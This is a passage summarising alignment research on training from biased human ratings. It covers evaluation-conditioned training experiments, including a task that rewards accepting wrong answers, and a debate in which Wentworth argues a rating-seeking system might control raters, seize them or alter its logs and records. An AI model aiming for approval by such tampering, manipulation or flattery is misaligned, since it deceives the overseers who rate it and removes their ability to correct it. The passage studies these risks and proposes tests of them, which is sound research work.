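Evaluation-conditioned training leaves flawed judgments in the data and describes their flaws to the model. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a short description of the evaluator to each training example. When the model is in use, the developer supplies a description of a better evaluator than any in the training data. The method relies on the model learning the way good answers vary with the evaluator and extending that pattern to the better evaluator.

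Their first experiment used political articles written from four standpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with none neutral. The team trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on these articles with correct standpoint labels, shuffled labels or no labels. When given the new label "UNBIASED", the model trained with correct labels treated opposing sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.4% for shuffled labels and 49.8% for no labels. The original model, without this training, scored 82.0%, though it refused requests more often. Correct labels therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in even-handedness caused by training on slanted articles.

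In the second experiment, a model checked users' answers to one-digit addition problems. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ points for accepting one, where $s$ was the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw a label showing how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a label of zero suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with about 48% for models trained with shuffled labels or none. But that average covers nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed.

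The test also differed fairly little from training. Whenever $s$ was below 1 in training, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it, so the model had seen evaluators who rewarded honesty. A harder test would use only evaluators who rewarded flattery in training.

Harris and colleagues describe the experiments as proofs of concept. The data were synthetic, each task involved a single exchange, and the model that graded political even-handedness was closely related to the one that wrote the articles. They also didn't compare the method with inoculation prompting, a similar technique that openly asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model links that behavior to the request.

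A developer using evaluator labels also has to know what was wrong with each judgment. The method looks promising when the fault is easy to state, such as "this rater saw only the log", though nobody appears to have tried that label. It helps less with a bias that all raters share and nobody has noticed.

### Local errors or general failure?

Researchers disagree about how much biased ratings matter for very capable systems. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that raters make systematic errors, and that a system that perfectly learned and maximized their ratings would kill them. Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, debate whether the danger is that general.

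Tyre assumes that a reward model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose value there. He suggests that if a system is given a trillion examples of happy situations, its concept of happiness may be fuzzy but have no important dimension left unconstrained. He also thinks the order of learning could help. A system might acquire simple aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people, before it can model the raters, and later training might not remove them. Harris and colleagues cite related evidence from experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors.

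Wentworth agrees that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere, but he worries about what the system learns to aim for. Ratings and happiness will sometimes differ during training because people misjudge even their own experiences. For example, waiting in line might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory. Whenever ratings and happiness differ, a system that aims for high ratings earns more reward than one that aims for happiness, so training favors aiming for ratings. Once in use, the system may have new ways to get high ratings, such as controlling the raters or changing the records.

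Tyre objects that raters would severely punish such actions in a simulation. Wentworth replies that this wouldn't help if the system understands how its training works. Such a system would not seize simulated raters, because the real raters would give it a bad rating, but it would seize the real raters if doing so got it a good one. It would be seeking good ratings in both cases, so it would never have to plan a deception. Tyre finds this plausible but does not fully agree, partly because GPT-4 seemed to him more like a collection of rules of thumb than a planner pursuing a single aim. Wentworth accepts that his argument applies less to such systems.

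The experiments on spurious features partly support each side. When the correlation was reversed, the hotel model's accuracy was 64%. If it had relied mainly on spurious features, it should have scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned a good deal about what makes a hotel better, as Tyre would expect. The simple neural network scored 25%, so spurious features mostly decided its choices. But neither system could influence a rater or discover how its training worked, and Wentworth's argument depends on a system that can do both.

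Tyre's view seems more reasonable for a model that ranks patient files, provided that the patients resemble those the doctors rated. The model can't change what the doctors see, and new examinations can reveal its errors. Wentworth's argument is stronger for an agent that can edit its own logs, because each new ability may let it earn approval in ways that no rater has had the chance to mark down. Researchers could test this argument by training an agent on ratings while it can't tamper with its logs, then making tampering possible and seeing whether the agent does it.
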